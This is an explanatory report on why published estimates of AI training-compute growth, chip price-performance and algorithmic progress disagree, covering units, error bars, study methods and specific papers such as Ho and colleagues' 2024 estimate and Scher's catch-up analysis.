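# Reconciling conflicting estimates of key quantities in AI forecasting

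## Which quantities do AI forecasts rest on, and when do two estimates of one conflict?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly extrapolate what goes into training AI models. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers rely on it because few other measurable quantities predict a model's abilities as well. So a forecaster wants to know how much compute developers will use to train their largest models in some future year, and how much each operation will accomplish by then.

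AI forecasts rest mostly on three yearly rates. The first is growth in training compute, the factor by which the compute used to train leading models rises each year. The second is growth in *price-performance*, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The third is *algorithmic progress*, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year as developers find better algorithms or data. Some authors call it software progress, since much of the gain may come from data.

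As of November 2026, the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown 5× a year since 2020. It also reports that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. The rate of algorithmic progress is less settled, with published central estimates ranging from about 3× to well over 10× a year.

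### How the rates multiply

*Effective compute* is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. For example, if today's algorithms reach some capability with a tenth of the compute needed a few years ago, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP relative to that earlier date.

E = A × C

Training compute breaks down further. Take the cost of a run, S, to be the share of the chips' price that the run uses up. Then

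C = S × P × L

where P is price-performance and L is the working life of a chip. If L stays put, the growth of C is the growth of S times the growth of P. Epoch AI's dashboard has training costs rising 3.5× a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 comes to 5.2, close to the 5× that it measures directly. The figures cover different periods, so some of that match is luck. On a logarithmic scale hardware supplies about a quarter of the growth in compute, and spending supplies the rest. Price-performance therefore already sits inside training compute, and anyone who multiplies all three rates together counts the hardware twice.

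With training compute growing 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, and 50× if it is 10×. In 2023 Epoch AI used a product of this kind to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its model multiplied projected spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gains, then found the year in which the result passed an estimate of the compute such AI would require. The median year was 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. Epoch AI took the rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision and adjusted it for other kinds of AI with a factor from a poll of its own staff.

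Effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency (A), is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses it but acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. The gain from an algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. In that case A has no single value, and two careful people who measure it at different scales will report different rates of algorithmic progress.

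Algorithmic progress of 3× a year compounds to 243× after five years, while 10× a year compounds to 100,000×, a gap of more than 400-fold. The gap is smaller in calendar time. If training compute also grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× or 50× a year, and a millionfold increase takes 5.1 or 3.5 years. These times are close because growth in training compute accounts for much of the increase in both cases. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the increase would take 12.6 or 6 years. Even these times may be too short, because a compute slowdown could also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on compute spending in this way.

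### Units and averages

Authors report growth rates as a yearly factor f, as orders of magnitude (OOM, powers of ten) per year, or as a doubling time. A yearly factor of f equals log₁₀ f OOM per year, or a doubling time of 0.301 / log₁₀ f years. For algorithmic progress, the doubling time of efficiency is also the time it takes the compute requirement to halve.

| Yearly factor | OOM per year | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
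|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× (chip price-performance) | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 7× |
| 3× (algorithmic progress, low) | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 243× |
| 5× (training compute) | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| 10× (algorithmic progress, high) | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

The choice of unit can hide a disagreement. A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three published rates of algorithmic progress as halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and treats them as nearly the same. But over five years they compound to gains of about 180×, 1,000× and 250×.

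The average of two growth estimates also depends on the units used. Suppose estimates of 3× and 10× a year deserve equal weight. The mean of the factors is 6.5× a year. The mean of the doubling times is 5.6 months, or 4.4× a year. The mean of the orders of magnitude is 0.74 a year, or 5.5×. Only averaging on the logarithmic scale (equivalently, taking the geometric mean) gives the same answer whether one averages before or after compounding, which here is about 4,900× after five years.

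Errors in these rates also tend to be multiplicative. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter, by a researcher who contributed to several of the published estimates, gives a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The interval is symmetric on a log scale, since each end is a factor of five from the best guess.

A logarithmic average gives a middle value, not an expected one. If gains of 3× and 10× a year were equally likely, the expected gain after five years would be about 50,000×, nearly all of it from the fast case. Someone planning for that case should keep both numbers rather than average them.

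### What an error bar covers

Any measured rate depends on which models are in the data. The *standard error* is an estimate of the typical size of the resulting error. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error, using a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. If errors follow the usual bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors either side of the estimate, a 90% interval 1.64 and a 95% interval 1.96. The literature on AI trends uses all three levels, so comparing raw error bars can mislead.

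In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1× a year since 2010, with a 90% interval from 3.7× to 4.6×. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the interval runs from 0.568 to 0.663 per year. Dividing half its width, 0.047, by 1.64 gives a standard error of 0.029 OOM per year, or about 7% of the yearly factor.

Epoch AI gets most such intervals by bootstrapping. Its analysts draw models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, refit the trend, and do this hundreds of times to see how much the slope varies. This measures *statistical error*, which comes from chance in which models were sampled and shrinks as data accumulate. It cannot detect *systematic error*, which shifts all of a method's results the same way however much data there is, because every refit uses the same assumptions.

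The newsletter article from Epoch AI gives an example from one of its author's own papers, which modelled algorithmic progress as a function of time alone and so assumed that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists behind the compute-slowdown paper, argued that this could bias the result so badly that the true rate might be as much as 9× slower. Resampling the data would not have revealed such a bias.

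If analysts overstate every model's training compute by the same factor, their estimate of its growth rate doesn't change, but an error that rises or falls over the years biases the estimate.

### Four reasons why two estimates differ

Two studies may have measured different quantities under the same name. From a single database, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.1× a year for notable models, 5.3× a year for models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released, and 9.5× a year for notable language models since mid-2017. The last figure is high because language models started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020; after that, compute for the largest language models grew about 5× a year. If two studies' estimates would still differ with unlimited, flawless data, they do not conflict, and the forecaster has to choose the one that measures the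 quantity the forecast needs.

When two estimates measure the same quantity, chance alone may explain the gap between them. The test divides the difference between the two rates, in orders of magnitude, by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors. If the result is under about 2, chance is enough to explain the gap. Epoch AI's estimate for the period after February 2022 was 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. The gap between this and the long-run 4.1× is 0.03 orders of magnitude and the combined standard error is 0.27, so the ratio is about 0.1. This agreement is weak, because a long-run trend of 2× or 10× would also have passed.

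The formula also assumes that the two estimates have independent errors, but these two are based partly on the same models. When estimates share data, it is better to test the difference between them directly. Epoch AI did this after splitting training compute into chip speed, number of chips and length of the run. The product of the three grew 4.27× a year, while compute measured directly grew 4.17× a year. Epoch AI recomputed the gap between these growth rates in each bootstrap sample and got a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7, which includes zero.

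Analysts can test for systematic error by changing one choice in the analysis, with the target and data source fixed, and checking whether the rate moves by more than its standard error. For example, Epoch AI estimated growth at the frontier since 2018 at 4.2× a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games, and at 3.3× with them. Leaving them out is defensible, but that choice shifts the estimate by about two and a half times the standard error of the 4.2× figure.

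Two estimates can differ, and both be right, because the quantity changed between the periods they cover. Applying one method to each period tests for this. The price-performance of AI chips grew an average of 49% a year over 2023 to 2025, but Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A study that ended in mid-2024 and one that began then would correctly report very different growth rates.

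A more recent break appears in data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. It depends on both compute and algorithms, so we can't tell from the break alone which of them sped up. Either way, a rate fitted to the years before 2026 is a doubtful guide to the present.

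Actual disputes tend to mix these. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares its own estimate of 16× to 60× a year with the older figure of 3×. The older figure covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, from 2012 to 2023. The newer one covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the refinement that follows pre-training. Because the target and the period both changed, the gap alone cannot show whether progress accelerated.

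Two estimates strictly conflict when they estimate the same quantity over the same period and still differ by more than chance allows. Whether they estimate the same quantity should be checked first, because the check takes no statistics and may show that there is no conflict. If a gap remains, all the estimates need a wider error bar if it comes from systematic error, while the old estimates should be dropped if it comes from real change.

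Physicists have faced this problem for much longer, and their version is simpler because constants of nature do not change between experiments. Their measurements of these constants have still disagreed by more than the stated errors. Since Raymond Birge's 1929 review of the constants, individual physicists and later standing committees have worked out rules for combining the measurements.

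## Do the estimates of algorithmic progress measure the same thing?

The physicists' rules assume repeated measurements of one quantity. Published rates of algorithmic progress don't all measure the same thing, though writers often quote them together as if they did. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a historical range of 3× to 60× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2× to 6×, citing one study from 2024. The 3× and 60× figures are the two that MIRI compared. They cover different periods and training stages, and they also measure progress on different tasks. The 3× is for predicting a few standard texts, while the 60× is for matching benchmark scores that somebody had already reached.

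Most of the estimates come either from fitting a formula to many models at once or from drawing a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The best-known rate, 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered more than 400 language models with test results on three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. For about 231 of the models, they had all the data they needed: how well the model predicted the text, when it came out, how many parameters it had (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and how much data it was trained on.

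They began with a scaling law, a formula from earlier experiments that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and A, B, α and β are constants. They mostly set E to zero because their data gave only a poor estimate of it. To account for algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with release date, so a 2022 model counts as larger than a 2016 model with the same N and D. Fitting the formula to all the models together then gives separate estimates of how the error changes with N and D and how it changes with release date. If doubling the data cuts the error by 5%, and a model released a year later with the same data also has 5% less error, then a year of progress is equivalent to doubling the data. Training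 compute is about 6 × N × D, so the gains in N and D multiply. If effective N and effective D each double every 17 months, effective compute doubles every 8½ months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its formula on models left out of the fit and estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, which matches the range in the Safety Report. In a February 2026 literature review for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, kept the central estimate of 3× but gave a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, recalculated on updated data. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of that interval is nearly 10×, so 3× is now close to the bottom of the interval.

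One problem is that newer models also tend to be bigger, so the fit has little basis for deciding how much of a fall in error is due to size and how much to date. The other is the assumption that laboratories are equally skilled, which Parker Whitfill questioned in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The rate of progress is the effect of date divided by the effect of dataset size. If the developers with the most data also differ from the rest in skill, the fit gets the effect of dataset size wrong. The fitted effect was around 0.04, which looks too small next to experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, and dividing by too small a number inflates the rate. Whitfill's first-pass figure for this inflation is a factor of nine. Because the rate sits in an exponent, applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce 3× a year to about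 1.13×.

Laboratories differ in how much performance they get from their compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. DeepSeek got 2.3× as much from each unit of compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60× as much. Even after adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41× as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

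Their formula gives each developer its own term, so it also helps check how much the equal-skill assumption distorts the rate. The gain shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first and last release periods, whose midpoints are about 19½ months apart. That is roughly 3.5× a year, and the same calculation on a mathematics benchmark gives 4.4×. These results give some support to the 3× estimate but don't prove it, because the years and the measure are different and the formula treats each developer's lead as constant over time.

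### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The higher figures come mostly from the simpler method. Aaron Scher, whose estimate MIRI published in December 2025, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The steps are these:

1. Choose a score, and list the models that reached it in order of release.
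2. Keep the first, and after that only those that used less training compute than every model before them.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. Its slope is the rate of progress at that score.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope was 16× a year. Scher also calculated a mean, using weights chosen by judgement, of 57×, rounded to "60×" in the post's title. For the following year, Scher expected 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

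The method's main advantage is that it needs no theory of how compute turns into ability. But each line passes through only a few models, between two and eight in Scher's main analysis, and the slopes ranged from about 2× a year at one score to 30,000× at another. Random errors in the compute estimates also tend to make progress look faster. If an analyst underestimates a model's compute, the model becomes the new record and bends the line downwards, but if the analyst overestimates it, the model usually drops out of the list.

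A wasteful model at the start of a trend line has a similar effect. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give progress of 5¹², or about 244 million×, a year. Scher recalculated the slopes leaving out one model at a time and concluded that outliers were not the main reason for the high rates, though some individual slopes changed a lot.

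### Both methods on one dataset

The warning about GPT-5 and Grok 4 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who tried several approaches on the same data. Individual benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Their main analysis supposes that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

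where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of models built to the same recipe, where b should not vary. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. With k in hand they calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6×.

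Nearly all the uncertainty is in k. The first two LLaMA families imply 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1, in which extra compute helped less, implies 20×. There were doubts about LLaMA 3.1 but no strong reason to drop it, so the estimated range runs from 1× to 50×.

They also used an ordinary regression to separate the effects of compute and date, which gave 20× (95% interval 7× to 40×). Fitting lines through the models that used the least compute, as Scher did, gave a median of 10×, with individual slopes from 2× to 400×. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, and not just within families, the rate fell to 2.7× or 3.5×, depending on which models they counted as the frontier. They expected this drop because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a k estimated across generations attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute.

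One team using one dataset therefore got central values ranging from 2.7× to 20×. Every variant estimates the same quantity, how fast the training compute needed for a given capability score falls, so the spread is a fair measure of how much the choice of method alone matters.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher is explicit about measuring *catch-up*, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached it. A forecaster who wants to know what the best models will do next year needs the frontier rate, which is how much more the leading developers will get from each operation at the scale they are about to use. Catch-up can be faster because a developer who follows can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing, a technique called distillation, and knows from the start that the goal is reachable. Nobody can observe the frontier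 rate directly, because it depends on what older algorithms would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

The two differ widely in the data of Mertens and colleagues. The 7.5× above is the gain that all developers shared. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, which a model first passed in January 2023. By the end of the sample, the compute needed had fallen 50-fold among ten major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months to March 2025, those are roughly 6× and 60× a year. Estimates in the literature range from about 3× to about 60× a year, and this dataset alone covers much of that range, depending on whether one measures the average developer or the model that needed the least compute.

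The result is the opposite for the most capable models. The compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the sample, and by the paper's decomposition that increase alone can account for the entire improvement in the best score. A catch-up rate is therefore the right one for forecasting the proliferation of dangerous capabilities, but not for forecasting frontier models.

Estimates also differ in whether they include distilled models. The Rosetta Stone analysis excludes them because a small model's training run does not include the compute that went into its teacher. Scher includes them because followers do learn from existing models in practice, and because developers often do not say which models are distilled. Including them changed the Rosetta Stone rate only from 6× to 5×.

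### Training and inference

The compute needed to run a finished model (*inference*) at a given quality of answer has also been falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures this through prices. It multiplies the number of tokens (chunks of text) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then tracks the cost of reaching a given score from April 2024 to late 2025. For models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score, costs fell 5× to 10× a year.

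A price includes profit margins and the cost of chips, so the estimate adjusts for both. It uses only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. It then divides the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware. The remaining improvement is 3.2× a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×), and 3.3× on a mathematics test (1.4× to 7.9×).

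This figure depends a good deal on which models are included. With every open-weight model, not only those on the price frontier, the adjusted rate on GPQA-Diamond is 0.85×, meaning that costs rose slightly. Prices also fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones. Before any hardware adjustment, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest band.

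Researchers disagree about whether rates of about 3× for training efficiency and inference efficiency support each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats them as agreeing measurements of efficiency on a fixed task and pools them. But a developer can use more compute in training to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run, which raises inference efficiency and lowers training efficiency.

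### Pre-training, post-training and data

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, by design. The later estimates include some of the gains from post-training, because benchmark scores reflect them, but not the compute it used, because developers rarely publish that figure. Leaving out this compute overstates algorithmic progress when post-training accounts for a large share of the total. Scher judged that post-training took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for the great majority of models in the sample. Some models, including Grok 4, used far more.

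Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they reach higher scores partly by using more compute at inference. If we count only training compute, the whole improvement looks like a gain in efficiency.

Whether an estimated rate of algorithmic progress includes better training data depends largely on the metric. Cleaner or better-targeted data do little to help a model predict a fixed set of Wikipedia articles, but they can greatly improve its score on a reasoning test. A rate measured in perplexity therefore mostly reflects better learning algorithms, while a rate measured in benchmark scores reflects both better algorithms and better data. The line between data and algorithms is also disputed. If one model writes the training text for another, one can count the gain as better data or as a better algorithm for producing data, and a reader who commented on Byrnes's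 essay (discussed below) argued for the second.

The table lists the main figures and what each one measures. The last row is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency gains were then about 4× a year.

| Source | Rate per year | Interval | Period | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 95%: 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64× | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given perplexity |
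| MIRI (Scher) | 16× median, about 60× weighted mean | 80%: 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× | 2023–2025 | Training compute to match a score already reached |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6×, 10× or 20× by method | 1× to 50×, 2× to 400×, 7× to 40× | From 2023 | Training compute for a combined capability score |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5× | – | 2022–2025 | Training compute for a given score, average developer |
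| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3× | 90%: 1.4× to 7.9× | 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model with a given score, less hardware gains |
| Amodei's guess | About 4× | – | 2025 | Unspecified mix of training costs |

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All the training rates in the table rely on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training models. They wanted to find the innovations behind the roughly 22,000× gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implies.

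*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments on small language models that changed one component at a time, such as the activation function, the normalisation or the optimiser, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a total of 21.7×, but applying all the changes together saved only 7.9×. Adding published estimates for untested changes, including better data, brought the total to about 76×. This leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained in the estimated 22,000× improvement between 2012 and 2023.

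They found most of the missing factor when they varied the size of the run. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced from 2017 on. For each, they trained a series of models ranging from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. In both designs the reducible error falls as a power of compute, but the exponent is −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the Transformer to match the error the Transformer reaches with around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29× as much to match a lower error. (Ho's review quotes slightly different measurements, 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶.) By the fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

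They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352× gain. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide compute between parameters and data, contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Ho's review extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP and gives a total of over 20,000× and a rate of 2.23× a year.

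The paper compares its rate of 2.1× a year with the 2024 estimate's 2.83×, but the two rates cover different lengths of time. A gain of 22,000× takes 9.6 years at 2.83× a year, while a gain of 3,360× takes 10.9 years at 2.1× a year. Spread over 10.9 years, the 22,000× gain is 2.5× a year, so the experiments and the historical data are closer than the paper's comparison suggests.

If two innovations supply 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains in bigger training runs, then much of the measured progress came from developers scaling up designs they already had. The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. For a series of Transformers of growing size, each with a mixture-of-experts design (one that activates only part of the network for each token), the efficiency advantage over an LSTM of equal performance grows 63% a year. The same models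 have a constant 2× advantage over an ordinary Transformer, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero.

Ho points out that this result relies on extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, and that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way. When they held the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they instead held only the formula's other constant fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. They also note that few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that Transformers scale better looks solid within the range they tested, but the total gain at frontier scale looks much less certain.

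*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats it as settled that the usual model, in which the effects of compute and algorithms multiply, is wrong. It sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Under this alternative, capability would stall if compute stopped growing, however good the algorithms became.

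### Three figures that agree by accident

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes compares the 2024 estimate from Epoch AI (a halving time of 8 months), Amodei's 4× (6 months) and the 3× from *The Price of Progress* (7½ months). He argues that they describe different things and that their agreement is no evidence for any of them.

Byrnes follows the scaling experiments on the 2024 estimate. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their runs. If the advantage over LSTMs had grown tenfold by 2025, Epoch AI's method would report progress of around 40% or 50% a year, although no algorithm had improved. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

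One commenter doubted that the method would make this mistake, because the dataset contains many models from after 2018, at different dates and scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. The objection is good in principle, but the same commenter conceded that size and date are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. This limits how well the fit can separate the effect of date from the effect of size. Byrnes replied that he was saying only that people easily misread the result, not that the method was mistaken.

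Amodei's figure puzzled Byrnes more, since 4× a year for seven years is about 16,000×. Commenters answered that Amodei was guessing at the current rate, which may be higher than in the past. Byrnes accepted this reading but still thought that Amodei must believe in a total of at least 3,000×. His explanation is double counting. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys many more, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5× gain from better software, but an outsider would see more compute and unchanged utilisation. Multiplying the company's gain by the growth in its compute counts the same improvement twice. The same can happen when engineers adapt their software to a new chip that handles low-precision arithmetic, because the chip's specifications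 already include the speed-up.

Published figures for large training runs fit this account. A commenter listed utilisation of 30% for a 2019 system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% for several runs since. The figure has varied by less than a factor of two in six years, even though engineers kept optimising throughout, and Byrnes revised his essay to include this point. We can only guess whether Amodei counted this way. He mentioned running models more efficiently on the hardware as one source of gains, but he gave no breakdown.

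For inference, Byrnes accepts the 3× figure and attributes it mainly to distillation. As the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, and each year a smaller model passes a given threshold. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough for the cost of a given score to keep falling as long as the teachers improve, because a better teacher makes a better student of the same size, so a smaller student can match last year's. The commenter largely agreed. If Byrnes is right, inference costs fall partly because frontier training runs grow, so the 3× figure is a poor measure of algorithmic progress in training.

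Others thought Byrnes's 30% a year was too low. One reader listed a dozen or more techniques from recent Chinese models that the scaling experiments never tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave about 2× by itself. A researcher who worked on the experiments replied that these techniques came after mid-2023, when the periods covered by both that study and Epoch AI's end. Byrnes had already raised his estimate of the gain from core algorithms since 2018, from 3–5× in the first version of the essay to 10× in the revised one.

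As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation for particular chips and 8× from better data, though he says this split is a guess. If the hardware share is right, the other three factors together come to 100×, or 1.9× a year. His figure for learning algorithms alone comes to under 1.3× a year. This is catch-up progress at a tiny scale, where the experiments also find slow gains.

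### Ho's estimate in 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone study, knew of most of these objections when writing the review for Epoch AI. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, accepts that Whitfill's criticism may be devastating for the 2024 paper, and largely accepts the scaling experiments. Yet the review's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, is more than three times the 2024 paper's well-known estimate.

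Ho's main reason is that different approaches all allow for rapid progress, and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Their results also fit Amodei's guess and what companies have reported for computer vision. In one comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which works out to progress of 2× to 5× a year. These arguments support "several times a year" better than they support 10×. The agreement between approaches is also weaker evidence if they share data or assumptions, and Byrnes's complaint about Amodei's figure applies here too.

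The increase to 10× comes from post-training, which Ho's guess includes and the earlier data mostly omit. Work that Ho co-wrote in 2025 put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some benchmarks. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training, but Ho warns against taking it seriously because the company published no reasoning for it. Multiplying that estimate by 3× for pre-training would give 9×, but Ho does not derive the guess this way.

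Ho also sees a reason to doubt a number this high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look very different. Ho attributes the discrepancy partly to scale and mostly to data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, and developers now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho is not sure that this explanation is sufficient, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Scale alone cannot explain the discrepancy either, since capabilities improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute.

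Benchmark scores may exaggerate the gain when developers train for the tests, and Ho lowers the rate slightly to account for this. Post-training compute is a larger problem because developers publish too little about it for anyone to fit a trend. This component raises Ho's guess above the older estimates, but it has the least data.

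## Why do estimates of hardware efficiency and compute growth differ?

Published estimates of how fast chip price-performance improves range from 17% to 59% a year, mostly because analysts count different operations, chips and prices. Annual growth rates for compute also differ: 5× for the largest training runs, 2.5× for the chips sold each quarter, 3× for OpenAI's spending on compute and 4× for Anthropic's. These compute rates can all be correct because they describe different stages, from budgets to chips to training runs.

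### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI has published two recent growth rates for AI chips, 37% a year (90% interval 30% to 45%) and 49% a year (36% to 66%). These equal 0.137 and 0.173 orders of magnitude a year, with standard errors of about 0.014 and 0.026. The gap is 1.2 combined standard errors, so chance could explain it. But the rates are estimates of different quantities, so they could differ even with perfect data.

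The 37% figure is a trend across chips, based on their release prices in Epoch AI's hardware database. For the 49% figure, Epoch AI divides the total speed of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, so each chip counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But buyers spent $32 billion on the GB300 that quarter and only $1.6 billion on the TPU, so the average stayed close to Nvidia's.

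Weighting by purchases also means that the average can rise while no individual chip gets much cheaper. Nvidia's H100 improved by only about 8% a year over the period, through price cuts and inflation. Most of the 49% came from the switch to newer chips after mid-2024, so the dates matter a great deal. Epoch AI publishes the spending and performance of each group of chips by quarter, which makes it possible to refit the trend over shorter windows:

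| Quarters in the fit | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 19% a year |
| 2024 and 2025 | 83% a year |
| All three years | 49% a year |

Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, because the first quarter lies well above the fitted line. The interval of 36% to 66%, which comes from resampling the twelve quarters, reflects the scatter around a single steady trend. The growth rates for both two-year windows fall outside it.

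### Which operations count

AI developers used to train models mostly with numbers stored in 32 bits. They have since moved to 16 bits and then 8, which are less precise but much faster on chips built for them. The H100 performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications in AI, perform about 15 times as many in 16-bit arithmetic (9.9 × 10¹⁴), according to Epoch AI.

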